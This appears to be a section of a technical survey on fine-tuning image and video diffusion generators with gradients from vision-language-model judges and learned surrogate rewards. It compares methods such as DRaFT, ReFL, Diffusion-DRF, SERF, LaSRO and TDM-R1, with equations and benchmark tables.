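Suppose a judge gives a 27% probability that a picture shows a dolphin riding a bike. The methods in the last two sections give the trainer only the 0.27, so the trainer has to compare many pictures to find out whether the dolphin or the bike was the problem. But if the judge's weights are open, the trainer can also compute the derivative of that 0.27 with respect to every pixel. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argue that reinforcement learning "discards useful information" when a reward is differentiable. In *Dual-Process Image Generation*, Luo, Granskog and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about VLM judges, whose gradients they consider a denser signal than reinforcement learning provides.

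To get a gradient, the trainer only has to use the judge's probability of "Yes" instead of a sampled token. The gradient then runs back from that probability through the VLM to the pixels, then through the image decoder and some of the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

### From "Yes" to the pixels

The score itself came from research on evaluating generators. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which puts the prompt into a fixed question, 'Does this figure show "..."? Please answer yes or no.', and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score:

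$$\mathrm{VQAScore}(x,c)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid x,\,q(c)).$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $q(c)$ is the question made from prompt $c$. Lin and colleagues wanted to replace CLIP-style scores, which often fail to distinguish captions that differ only in word order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a benchmark where a model has to match two pictures with two captions, CLIP matched all of them correctly 7.8% of the time and PickScore 6.8%, both below the 16.7% expected by chance. People scored 85.5%. VQAScore did two to five times as well as these CLIP-style scores on Winoground and a similar benchmark, even with VLMs not trained for the purpose. *DEPICT*, an evaluation method from October 2026, still uses the same question and probability as one of its components, and adds more detailed questions.

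A trainer can maximise this probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, let $p$ be the probability of "Yes" and $d=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$ the difference between the two logits. The gradients are

$$\nabla_x p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_x d,\qquad \nabla_x\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla_x d,\qquad \nabla_x\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\nabla_x d.$$

For any one picture they all point in the same direction. They differ in the factor in front of $\nabla_x d$:

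| Probability of "Yes" | Factor for the probability | Factor for its logarithm | Factor for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 27% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

The gradient of the judge's probability of "Yes" is almost zero for a picture that fails badly, which is where training needs it most. Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes this, and the gradient still fades as the probability approaches 1. The logarithm also changes the goal, because raising one picture from 1% to 2% now counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) instead differentiates the log-odds with respect to the image, which gives a gradient that doesn't fade as the probability approaches 1.

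*SKILL.PNG* (2026) backpropagates through a frozen VLM to the pixels of an image, without using a generator. It adjusts the pixels to make the VLM more likely to give the desired answers to a user's requests. The loss contains only the answers' token probabilities, so it doesn't require the image to look like anything to a person.

The main worry about this approach is that the gradient shows how to change the judge's answer, which doesn't always fix the picture. Training a generator's weights is more restrictive than editing pixels freely, but it doesn't remove the problem. Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated this by fine-tuning a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and acquired cat-like textures.

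### From the pixels to the weights

Let $x_0$ be the finished picture in the generator's compressed representation, $D$ the decoder that turns it into pixels, and $R$ the reward. If the trainer backpropagates through the last $K$ denoising steps, the gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{\partial x_{k-1}}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{k-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_0}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\!D(x_0)}R.$$

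Read from right to left, the factors give the change to the pixels that would raise the reward, the matching change to the compressed picture, the change to the noisier picture $k-1$ steps before the end, and the change to the weights that would produce it. Setting $K$ to the total number of steps gives the exact gradient. Using a smaller $K$ treats the picture entering the last $K$ steps as a constant, which saves computation but biases the gradient.

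Truncation also helps keep the early steps from dominating the gradient. The factor $\partial x_0/\partial x_{k-1}$ is a product of $k-1$ matrices, one for each remaining step. If each matrix stretched the gradient by 10%, the contribution from the fifth-to-last step would grow by a factor of 1.5, and the contribution from the first of 50 steps by a factor of 107.

Researchers worked out this half of the method in 2023 with judges that return a number directly. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such a judge on 137,000 comparisons by human annotators, then used its gradient in Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). ReFL relies on their finding that the judge can score a picture before sampling finishes if the generator predicts the clean picture from the noisy one. With 40 denoising steps, these predictions all scored badly during the first 15 steps, and good and bad pictures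 became easy to tell apart after about 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without tracking gradients to a random point in the last ten steps, takes one step with gradients, predicts the clean picture and backpropagates the judge's score through that step. It also keeps training on the ordinary pretraining loss to limit overfitting.

Clark and colleagues instead scored the finished picture. Their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), can backpropagate through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To fit this in memory, they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, and trained only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen network. But backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps worked better. Gradients exploded as $K$ grew, results on an aesthetic reward declined for $K$ above 10, and $K=1$ gave the best reward for the compute.

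Training the last step alone can change what a picture contains because the same network performs every step, so a change learned at the end affects the whole run. When Clark and colleagues switched the new weights on for only part of the sampling, they found that the early steps needed them too.

ReFL and DRaFT differ on whether to use only the last step's gradient. Xu and colleagues report that doing so made training very unstable and gave bad results, so they chose a random step for ReFL. The difference may come from other parts of the setup, such as DRaFT's use of LoRA. For a VLM judge on video, *Diffusion-DRF* reports better results with four steps than with one, so the best $K$ seems to depend on the generator and the reward.

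Clark and colleagues also introduced DRaFT-LV, a variant that gets more training signal from each picture. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture several times, denoises each copy in one step and sums the reward gradients. With two copies, training was about twice as efficient as with $K=1$ alone and used around 10% more compute.

### Asking a VLM about one prompt at a time

Luo and colleagues connected the two halves. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a desired answer:

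$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p\big(a_i\mid x,\,q,\,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\big),$$

where $q$ is a question about picture $x$ and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. This is the loss that developers use to teach a VLM to answer questions. Here the VLM stays frozen and the gradient goes to the image generator. The answer is nearly always "Yes", so in practice the sum has one term.

For a generator with many denoising steps, training works as follows:

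1. Generate pictures from the prompt without tracking gradients.
2. Add noise to a picture, and have the generator predict the velocity once, this time with gradients.
3. Compute the clean-image estimate, $\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. An off-the-shelf VLM cannot make sense of a noisy picture, so it sees this estimate instead.
4. Show the VLM the estimate and the question, and backpropagate the loss into LoRA weights.

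Luo and colleagues train separate LoRA weights for each prompt and question, usually on 100 starting noises. This takes at most three minutes on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

They tested the method on CommonsenseT2I, a benchmark of 150 pairs of prompts that leave something for the generator to infer. For example, a pen in a cup of water should look bent. GPT-4o wrote a question to check each inference, following handwritten examples such as "Does the straw look bent underwater?" Idefics2, an open VLM, judged the images during training, and GPT-4o marked the final images as right or wrong. In half of the tests, GPT-4o also added detail to the prompt before generation.

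| Generator | Prompt | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell, one step | Original | 24.4% | 44.5% |
| Flux Schnell, one step | Expanded | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| Flux Dev, 28 steps | Original | 17.8% | 41.5% |
| Flux Dev, 28 steps | Expanded | 44.2% | 58.2% |

Training helped in all four settings, but expanding the prompt without training helped more than training on the original prompt. Combining the two worked best because some prompts failed no matter how fully they described the scene. The largest gain was on biological laws, where Flux Schnell rose from 4.4% to 48.5% with the original prompts. With expanded prompts, its score on animal behaviour fell slightly, from 70.8% to 66.7%.

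Each prompt had its own weights, so these figures don't show that the generator's common sense improved in general. Luo and colleagues do show a few examples of transfer. For instance, weights trained on one picture of a living room from a robot vacuum's viewpoint also lowered the camera in pictures of an art museum and a car park.

Better questions and a better judge both improved results. GPT-4o's questions covered the right inference 82% of the time. Replacing them with questions based on the benchmark's own answers increased the gain from 20.1 to 28.2 percentage points. Using Idefics2 instead of the older LLaVA as the judge improved results by 14.5%. On 1,200 pictures that a person had labeled right or wrong, Idefics2's judgments matched the labels 80.9% of the time and LLaVA's 72.5%.

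Because the judge accepts pictures as well as text, the trainer can draw instructions on the generated image. Luo and colleagues overlaid a red line and asked the judge whether the horizon lined up with it. The average distance between the horizon and the line fell from 22% of the image height to 17%, compared with 19% for a more detailed prompt. But when they used a red line to show how thick a cartoon's outlines should be, training sometimes turned the outlines red.

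### Training a judge whose "yes" is the reward

Off-the-shelf VLMs have learned to answer questions, not to rank pictures by quality. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains them to do so. The judge receives a prompt, two pictures made from it and a list of criteria, and answers whether the second picture is better than the first. The reward is still the probability of "yes". The judges have 1 to 26 billion parameters and were trained on pairs of pictures and on explanations written by a stronger model. A judge can give its answer before its explanation, so fine-tuning the generator needs only the judge's first token.

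Before fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues generate several candidates for each prompt with the original generator, have the judge compare them in pairs, and keep the winners as reference pictures. ReFL then changes the generator to make the judge more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a new picture is better than the reference. The fine-tuned generator scored 83.6 on prompt matching when the references were the best two of 16 candidates, and 80.6 when they were the worst two. A weak reference is easy to beat, so the probability of "yes" soon gets close to 1, where its gradient disappears, as the table of factors above shows. That would explain the lower score, though Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

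Training with larger judges generally produced better generators. The generator scores in the table below come from people who checked whether the pictures contained the key elements of the prompt. The judge's accuracy is its agreement with human preferences on public datasets that differ from its training data.

| Size of judge | Judge's accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
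| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

For FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, most of the gain came with the two-billion-parameter judge, and a judge 13 times larger added only 1.2 points. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 kept improving with larger judges. When the judge grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, the full version of Seedream gained 3.2 points, and a version with about a fifth of the parameters gained 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that large generators need large judges. A judge's accuracy doesn't fully predict how good the resulting generator will be. The judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters are equally accurate on unfamiliar pairs, but the Seedream models trained with them differ by 2.1 points.

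The same pattern held for video. People compared the output of ByteDance's Seedance generator before and after training. The share who preferred the trained version exceeded the share who preferred the original by 28 percentage points when the model was trained with the smallest judge, and by 49 when it was trained with the largest.

The form of the reward made less difference. With the eight-billion-parameter judge, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of "yes" with a number from a reward head, scoring one picture at a time in both cases. Using the probability of "yes" gave results 0.8 points higher on FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 points higher on Seedream. Adding reference pictures raised them by another 1.4 and 0.6 points. A reward head also has a gradient, so the best reason to use token probabilities may be that they don't require retraining the VLM.

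### Getting a gradient from a written answer

The probability of "Yes" combines many possible faults into one number. A written explanation contains more detail, but the judge normally samples its words, which breaks the gradient. *Diffusion-DRF* avoids the sampling by fixing the words in advance.

Before training, a language model breaks each video caption into objects, attributes, relations and actions, and turns these into questions. The questions cover whether the video matches the caption, whether its motion is physically plausible, and whether it looks good. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then writes a reference answer to each question, including an explanation of under 50 words. For questions about physics and visual quality, it is also given a real video that fits the caption. Only examples whose answers are all "Yes" stay in the training set, which leaves 24,252 questions and 5,077 of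 about 25,000 videos.

During training, the generator makes its own video from the caption. The judge sees frames from this video, the question and the reference answer, and computes how probable each word of that answer would have been. The loss is the average over all tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\big(y_i^{(t)}\mid x,\,q_i,\,y_i^{(<t)}\big),$$

where $y_i^{(t)}$ is token $t$ of the reference answer to question $q_i$, and $M$ is the total number of tokens. The words before token $t$ always come from the reference answer, a technique called teacher forcing. The judge samples nothing, so every term has a gradient, and one badly predicted word cannot affect the context for the next.

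Suppose the reference answer is "Yes, a dog runs behind the child", and the generated video has no child in it. The judge might give the token "child" a probability of 0.05, which contributes 3.0 to the sum. If the video did show a child, the probability might be 0.8, which contributes 0.22. Words such as "the" are easy to predict in both cases and contribute almost nothing, so most of the gradient comes from words that the video contradicts.

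This reward measures how well the video fits one particular wording, rather than what the judge would generate on its own. A good video that calls for a different explanation gets a worse score, which *Diffusion-DRF* lists among its limitations.

Fine-tuning raised the 1.3-billion-parameter generator Wan2.1's score from 52.99 to 55.38 on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that combines 18 measures of video quality. The gain is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.26 across three runs with different random seeds. In a blind test, sixteen raters preferred the fine-tuned generator's video in 29% of comparisons and the original's in 17%, and called the rest ties. The method also raised the benchmark score of a second generator, CogVideoX, from 49.52 to 51.89.

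The choice of questions had a large effect:

| Questions used in training | Overall | Creativity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 |
| Match with the caption | 52.15 | 49.41 | 55.64 |
| Visual quality | 52.45 | 50.53 | 51.28 |
| Physical plausibility | 51.81 | 37.04 | 56.28 |
| Caption and physics | 53.55 | 50.56 | 55.78 |
| Caption and quality | 53.92 | 52.34 | 54.65 |
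| Quality and physics | 53.20 | 44.50 | 55.64 |
| All | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 |

Training on any one kind of question made the generator worse overall. Training on physics alone gave a high physics score but made the videos much less creative, presumably because simple videos break fewer physical laws. Training on any two kinds gave a better generator than the original, and using all of them was clearly best. But a much simpler reward, the log-probability of "Yes" to "Does this video match the prompt?", scored 53.70, about as well as the pairs, so splitting the prompt into many questions is not enough by itself.

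Judge size mattered here too. A judge with one billion parameters brought the overall score to 53.10, one with three billion to 53.72, and one with seven billion to 55.38. The smallest gain is within the noise. (The smallest judge also comes from a different family of models, so size isn't the only difference.)

The most important restriction is that the method needs real videos. When the judge answers questions about physics and visual quality during training, it receives a real video alongside the generated one. The score was 53.15 without this reference and 53.06 with a real video of something else, so almost the entire gain vanished. Fine-tuning directly on the real videos reached only 53.42, so the generator isn't simply copying them. The references weren't enough on their own either, since the score was just 53.30 with bare yes-or-no answers instead of written explanations. Matched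 references with written explanations also worked on a second collection of videos, scoring 55.15. The "free" in the paper's title therefore means free of preference labels and reward-model training, but a developer still needs a captioned real video for every training prompt.

*Diffusion-DRF* also tests the claim that a judge's gradient shows which parts of the output to change, by inserting blur, noise or a short freeze into about 10% of each of 200 clips. An evenly spread gradient would put 10% of its strength on the faults. The gradient from yes-or-no answers put about 13% there, and the gradient from the full method put 25%. Questions about the caption mostly revealed faults in things the caption mentions, while questions about quality and physics also revealed faults in the background. These results support the claim fairly well for detailed answers, but the gradient from a bare "Yes"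 only slightly indicates where the fault is.

### What the gradient costs

The trainer needs the judge's weights, which rules out closed models. How much this matters depends on the task. On the 1,200 labelled pictures from Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotator 81.8% of the time and the open model Gemma 3 27B 81.1%, so the trainer would lose very little by using the open model on that task.

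Everything between the decoder and the judge also has to be differentiable. Ordinary VLM code may resize the picture and cut it into patches with an image library that doesn't record derivatives. The trainer then has to rewrite these operations in a deep-learning framework, which is tedious but usually possible. Clark and colleagues did this for JPEG compression and trained a generator to make pictures that change little when compressed. They also backpropagated through an object detector, using its confidence scores and box areas instead of a count, to train a generator to leave people out of its pictures of a farmers' market.

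Memory is the larger obstacle. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the VLM took 21 gigabytes and the 12-billion-parameter image generator 44. Switching to a generator with 1.6 billion parameters let them train on two 24-gigabyte consumer GPUs. Video is harder, and *Diffusion-DRF* measures what each saving costs in quality:

| Denoising steps with gradients | Frames shown to the judge | Memory per GPU | VBench-2.0 |
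|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 75 GB | 55.38 |
| 3 | 10 | 69 GB | 55.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 63 GB | 54.36 |
| 1 | 10 | 56 GB | 53.16 |
| 4 | 8 | 71 GB | 54.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 65 GB | 51.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 62 GB | 50.83 |

Cutting denoising steps saves memory with less harm than cutting frames. Going from four steps to two saves 12 gigabytes and lowers the score by one point, while going from ten frames to four saves 10 gigabytes and leaves the generator worse than before training, probably because the judge can no longer follow the motion it is supposed to assess. The lighter decoder is a better option still, since at two steps it saves 18 gigabytes and lowers the score by about 0.3 points.

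### Using one gradient at many noise levels

The remaining cost comes from sending the gradient through the denoising steps at all. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, avoid it with a method called SERF, from November 2026:

1. Generate a picture $x$ with the ordinary deterministic sampler, without tracking gradients.
2. Compute the reward gradient once, at the finished picture, and store $g=\lambda\nabla_x r(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward.
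3. Add fresh noise to the picture at several random noise levels.
4. At each level, train the generator's velocity toward the original generator's velocity, shifted by the stored gradient.

In the notation of the background section, where the sampler subtracts the velocity at each step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SERF}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-\big(v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)-g\big)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon.$$

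Anchoring to the original velocity $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ replaces a separate KL penalty. Because step 2 stores the gradient, the trainer can finish with the judge before updating the generator, so their intermediate results don't need to be in memory at the same time. In the main experiments, each picture supplied four training targets.

SERF and DRaFT-LV both add noise to a finished picture, but DRaFT-LV does so only at the last noise level and calls the judge again for each noisy copy. ReFL covers more noise levels, but its judge has to score a rough guess at the clean picture, while SERF's judge scores only finished pictures.

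SERF's shortcut is to apply the same correction at every noise level. The exact correction would be $J^\top\nabla r$, with the same matrix $J$ as in McAllister and colleagues' analysis. SERF replaces $J$ with the identity matrix, which assumes that any change to the noisy picture appears unaltered in the finished one. If sampling shrinks a change to a third of its size, SERF's correction is three times too large but still points the right way. If sampling turns it into a different change, the direction can be wrong. Passaro and colleagues prove that the average correction points toward higher reward in a simplified model where the possible finished pictures follow a normal distribution. They also train more often at low noise levels, where the approximation should be most accurate.

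Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about three GPU-hours, and training still worked with rollouts of only five denoising steps. Adjoint Matching, which carries the gradient back through the sampling process more accurately, took about 13 times as long to reach a comparable reward. The next table compares generators at nearly the same PickScore, about 23.4. Drift is the Fréchet inception distance between a generator's pictures and the original model's, and diversity measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ.

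| Method | Drift (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 221.3 | 0.063 |
| Adjoint Matching | 191.6 | 0.059 |
| SERF | 144.9 | 0.095 |

The original generator had a diversity of 0.128, so SERF lost some variety too, but much less than the others.

Passaro and colleagues ran these tests with PickScore and a similar preference model, not with a VLM's probability of "Yes". SERF could use that probability instead, which would remove much of the memory cost that *Diffusion-DRF* tries to reduce. But a VLM's gradient may be less reliable than PickScore's, and SERF would repeat any error in it at every noise level.

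## Training a differentiable stand-in for the judge

To use a surrogate reward, the trainer collects the judge's verdicts on the generator's outputs, fits a differentiable model to them, and fine-tunes the generator using that model's gradient. This requires only the judge's verdicts, not its gradients, so the judge can be a closed model. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the judge, so backpropagating through it takes less compute.

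Even a yes-or-no judge can yield a useful slope this way. In the one-number example from the background section, where the outputs $x$ centre on $-1$ and the judge answers yes above 0, let the surrogate be a straight line, fitted to the verdicts by least squares. With many samples its slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=0.242,$$

which is exactly the gradient of the expected reward. (The two are equal for any reward if the outputs follow a normal distribution.) The line also makes better use of the verdicts. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the slope takes about 210 of them, while the score-function estimator needs about 310 even with the best constant baseline.

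But the line is a poor model of the judge. At $x=6$ it predicts a reward of 1.85, although the judge never gives more than 1. The line's slope is right only for outputs like the ones it was fitted to, and fine-tuning changes the outputs, so the slope can become wrong during training.

### Stand-ins written by hand

Some rewards are computed by programs that developers understand well enough to rewrite in differentiable form. For example, Clark and colleagues used differentiable JPEG compression as a stand-in for Black and colleagues' file-size reward. Passaro and colleagues tested SERF on this stand-in, minimising the squared difference between a picture and its compressed copy at JPEG quality 75. In a few selected comparisons at nearly equal error, SERF's pictures kept more of the subject's detail than those from other methods.

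A hand-written differentiable version of a reward often changes what is measured as well as smoothing it. For example, an image that loses little detail when compressed usually makes a small file, but compression error and file size are different measures. Similarly, the sum of a detector's confidences can differ from the number of objects it detects.

For SERF's GenEval results, Passaro and colleagues trained on PickScore or HPSv2.1, which are already differentiable, and used GenEval only as a test, so they didn't use a stand-in for its object detector. After training on PickScore, accuracy on 200 GenEval prompts rose from 63.3% to 69.0%.

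Nobody can write out a smooth version of a closed VLM by hand, so the trainer has to learn one from its answers.

### A surrogate that reads the compressed picture

*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaSRO, a surrogate method for generators that make a picture in one or two steps. Policy gradients are hard to use with these generators. A two-step sampler adds noise only once, between the steps, so the second step has no probability to raise or lower and DDPO can train only the first. Adding noise only once also produces little variety from a given starting point. Finally, the second step turns a very noisy picture into a finished one all at once, so a small change to its input can greatly change the picture and its reward.

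LaSRO works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate several pictures from different starting noises, and keep the result after one step as well as after two.
2. Have the judge score them. Pick a winner and a loser among the one-step pictures, and another pair among the two-step pictures.
3. Train the surrogate $R_\psi$ to score the winner higher, by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(R_\psi(z^w,c)-R_\psi(z^l,c)\big)$, where $z^w$ and $z^l$ are the two pictures in the generator's compressed representation.
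4. After this pretraining, fine-tune the generator on the surrogate's gradient for a number of updates, saving new winners and losers along the way.
5. Refit the surrogate on the new pairs, then go back to step 4.

The surrogate is the encoder half of SDXL, an open image generator, with a small convolutional network on top. It takes the compressed image, or latent, as input, so the gradient does not pass through the judge or the image decoder. The generator also keeps training on its original distillation loss, which limits how far it drifts. The surrogate learns only from which image the judge ranked higher, so any judge that can rank outputs works, but a group of images with tied verdicts provides no training pair.

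Jia and colleagues first used ImageReward as the judge and ignored its gradient. These are the average ImageReward scores on a set of prompts that they did not train on:

| Generator | Steps | Before | After LaSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-1B-LCM | 1 | 0.609 | 0.946 |
| SSD-1B-LCM | 2 | 0.781 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 0.817 | 0.904 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2 | 0.839 | 0.957 |

With two steps, versions of DDPO and Diffusion-DPO adapted to SSD-1B-LCM reached only 0.830 and 0.821, and repeated filtering reached 0.836.

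Two further experiments used rewards closer to those from a judge that answers in words. In the first, a VLM answered yes-or-no questions about whether each object in the prompt was present and had the right attribute, and the reward was the share of yes answers. The second used a description-matching reward like the one in Black and colleagues' animal experiment. LaSRO beat filtering on both, while the other reinforcement-learning methods were unstable.

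Jia and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on ImageReward's own gradient, but the surrogate worked better, which is surprising because it only imitates ImageReward. They think this is partly because the surrogate tolerates noise in the reward. The surrogate also had the advantage of being trained on this generator's one-step and two-step pictures, which ImageReward was not trained on.

Skipping the decoder saves memory with any latent reward model, whether or not it imitates another judge. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies latent rewards to few-step video generators, where decoding is especially demanding. But a latent reward model works only with generators that share its compressed representation.

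A model built from a diffusion generator can also score a picture that is still noisy. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, added a scoring head, and trained the new model on 1.4 million human preferences, with random amounts of noise added to the pictures. They argue that a model that can generate good pictures must already represent composition and fine detail, which VLMs tend to neglect in favour of what a picture contains. On one preference benchmark, their model agreed with people 74.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a version of HPSv3 of similar size. They used the scores as rewards for individual denoising steps in a policy gradient, so they didn't need the reward model's gradient. The same design could learn from a VLM's verdicts instead of people's.

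### TDM-R1

*TDM-R1* applies the surrogate idea to a four-step generator. The generator comes from Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), a distillation method that trains a few-step student to match the distribution of a many-step teacher's pictures at each stage.

*TDM-R1* tests the obvious alternative of adding one of the losses from the earlier sections to the distillation loss. With DGPO, a group-based preference loss, the reward rose a little, then fell, and the pictures became blurry. According to the paper, this happens because most methods for black-box rewards amount to weighted denoising losses. The best prediction under a denoising loss is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, and that average is blurry even if each picture is sharp. A four-step sampler has to jump most of the way to this average, whereas a 40-step sampler moves only slightly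 toward it before predicting again.

TDM-R1 therefore keeps the denoising loss away from the generator and uses it to train the surrogate.

**Rewards for unfinished pictures.** The surrogate has to score the generator's pictures at every stage, but the judge scores only finished ones. The natural reward for an unfinished picture $x_k$ is the average reward of the pictures it could still become:

$$r(x_k,c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid x_k)}[r(x,c)].$$

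With a noisy sampler, an unfinished picture can lead to many finished ones, so the reward of one finished picture is only a rough estimate of their average reward. TDM's sampler is deterministic, so each unfinished picture leads to exactly one finished picture, whose reward is the exact value. In *TDM-R1*'s experiments, training with noisy sampling was slower and ended at a lower reward. Even with deterministic sampling, every stage of a rollout gets the same reward, so the surrogate can learn which features matter at each stage only by comparing different rollouts.

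**Better and worse groups.** The surrogate is itself a diffusion model, $p_\phi$. As in DPO, its reward is a log-ratio to a reference model:

$$\tilde r_\phi(x_k,c)\approx\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{k:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{k:T}\mid c)}\Big]+\beta\log Z(c),$$

where $x_{k:T}$ is the picture together with a series of ever noisier copies of it. In practice, the reward is high if $p_\phi$ denoises those copies better than the reference does.

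For each prompt, the trainer generates a group of pictures and computes their group-relative advantages $A_i$. Pictures with a positive advantage form the better group $\mathcal G^+$, and the rest form the worse group $\mathcal G^-$. The reward of a group is the sum of its pictures' surrogate rewards, each weighted by $|A_i|$, and the surrogate minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\mathcal G^+)-R(\mathcal G^-)\big),\qquad R(\mathcal G)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}|A_i|\,\tilde r_\phi(x_k^i,c).$$

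If four pictures receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the better group contains one picture with weight 1.73 and the worse group contains three with weight 0.58 each. The two groups always have the same total weight because advantages sum to zero, so the unknown $\log Z$ cancels. LaSRO compares a single winner and loser, whereas this grouping uses every verdict and gives more weight to the pictures whose rewards are furthest from the mean.

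*TDM-R1* uses a running average of the surrogate's recent weights as the reference. A fixed reference holds the surrogate back as the generator improves, and it gave worse results and less stable training. Occasionally copying the surrogate's current weights into the reference is risky, because the surrogate may have just overfitted to noisy rewards.

**The generator's loss.** The generator maximises the surrogate reward and pays a penalty for drifting from the teacher $p_\psi$:

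$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_k\big[-\tilde r_\phi(x_k,c)\big]+\beta_g\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,k}\,\|\,p_\psi\big).$$

Here $p_{\theta,k}$ is the distribution of the generator's stage-$k$ pictures after adding more noise, and the teacher's distribution has the same noise level. Unlike Flow-GRPO's step-by-step penalty, this penalty compares only the overall distributions, so a picture can take a different route without being penalized for it. Training requires the score function of the generator's own distribution, which is unknown, so another diffusion model learns it by continually denoising the generator's latest outputs. Training therefore involves five models: the generator, the teacher, the surrogate, its running average, and the model that tracks the generator.

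Each round generates a group of samples, collects the judge's verdicts on them, and then updates the surrogate, the tracking model, and the generator, in that order. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each reward-trained score comes from a generator trained only on that task. A network evaluation is one run of the generator's network.

| Generator | Network evaluations per picture | GenEval | Words on a sign |
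|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 63% | 59% |
| Original with Flow-GRPO | 80 | 95% | 92% |
| TDM, before reward training | 4 | 61% | 55% |
| TDM-R1 | 4 | 92% | 95% |

On GenEval, accuracy rose from 61% to 92% with four evaluations, while the original model reached only 63% with 80 evaluations. Most of the improvement came from placing objects correctly (23% to 93%), combining objects with the right colours (44% to 91%) and counting (49% to 88%). Flow-GRPO still scores three points higher, but uses 20 times as much compute per picture. Five measures of quality and preference that were not part of the reward also rose, though some only slightly.

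Because GenEval uses a detector, the result is weak evidence about a VLM that answers in words. *TDM-R1* also used a text reader and learned preference scores as rewards. A detector applies the same rule to every picture, and a surrogate would presumably have more trouble imitating a judge whose answers vary with phrasing or sampling.

The surrogate is a diffusion model, so it can also generate images. With 80 evaluations, it scored 89% on GenEval, lower than the four-step generator that learned from it.

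### When the generator leaves the surrogate's data

The main objection to a surrogate is that it is reliable only near its training data, and training the generator on the surrogate's gradient moves its outputs away from that data. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, warn of reward hacking with learned rewards in general.

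To see how this happens, suppose the judge in the one-number example instead returns yes only if $x$ is between 0 and 2. With the outputs centred on $-1$, the fitted line has a slope of 0.238, which is again correct. The best value for the mean is 1, but if the line is not refitted, its slope stays positive and updates keep raising the mean past 1. When the mean reaches 3, the correct slope is $-0.238$, so every further update lowers the judge's reward while the surrogate's prediction keeps rising.

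In *Noise Projection*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left the image generator, SDXL, unchanged and trained a small network, the projector, to adjust its starting noise. They generated pictures from 300 random seeds and had a VLM score from 0 to 9 how well each picture expressed each meaningful token of the prompt. They then trained a small surrogate model to predict those scores from the starting noise and the token alone, without the picture. The surrogate outputs a probability for each of the ten scores, and the projector learns to raise the expected score. No gradient has to pass through the VLM, the decoder or any of the denoising steps, so this approach needs about as little compute as a surrogate can. The surrogate's task is very hard, though, because it has to predict both what SDXL will draw and how the VLM will score it.

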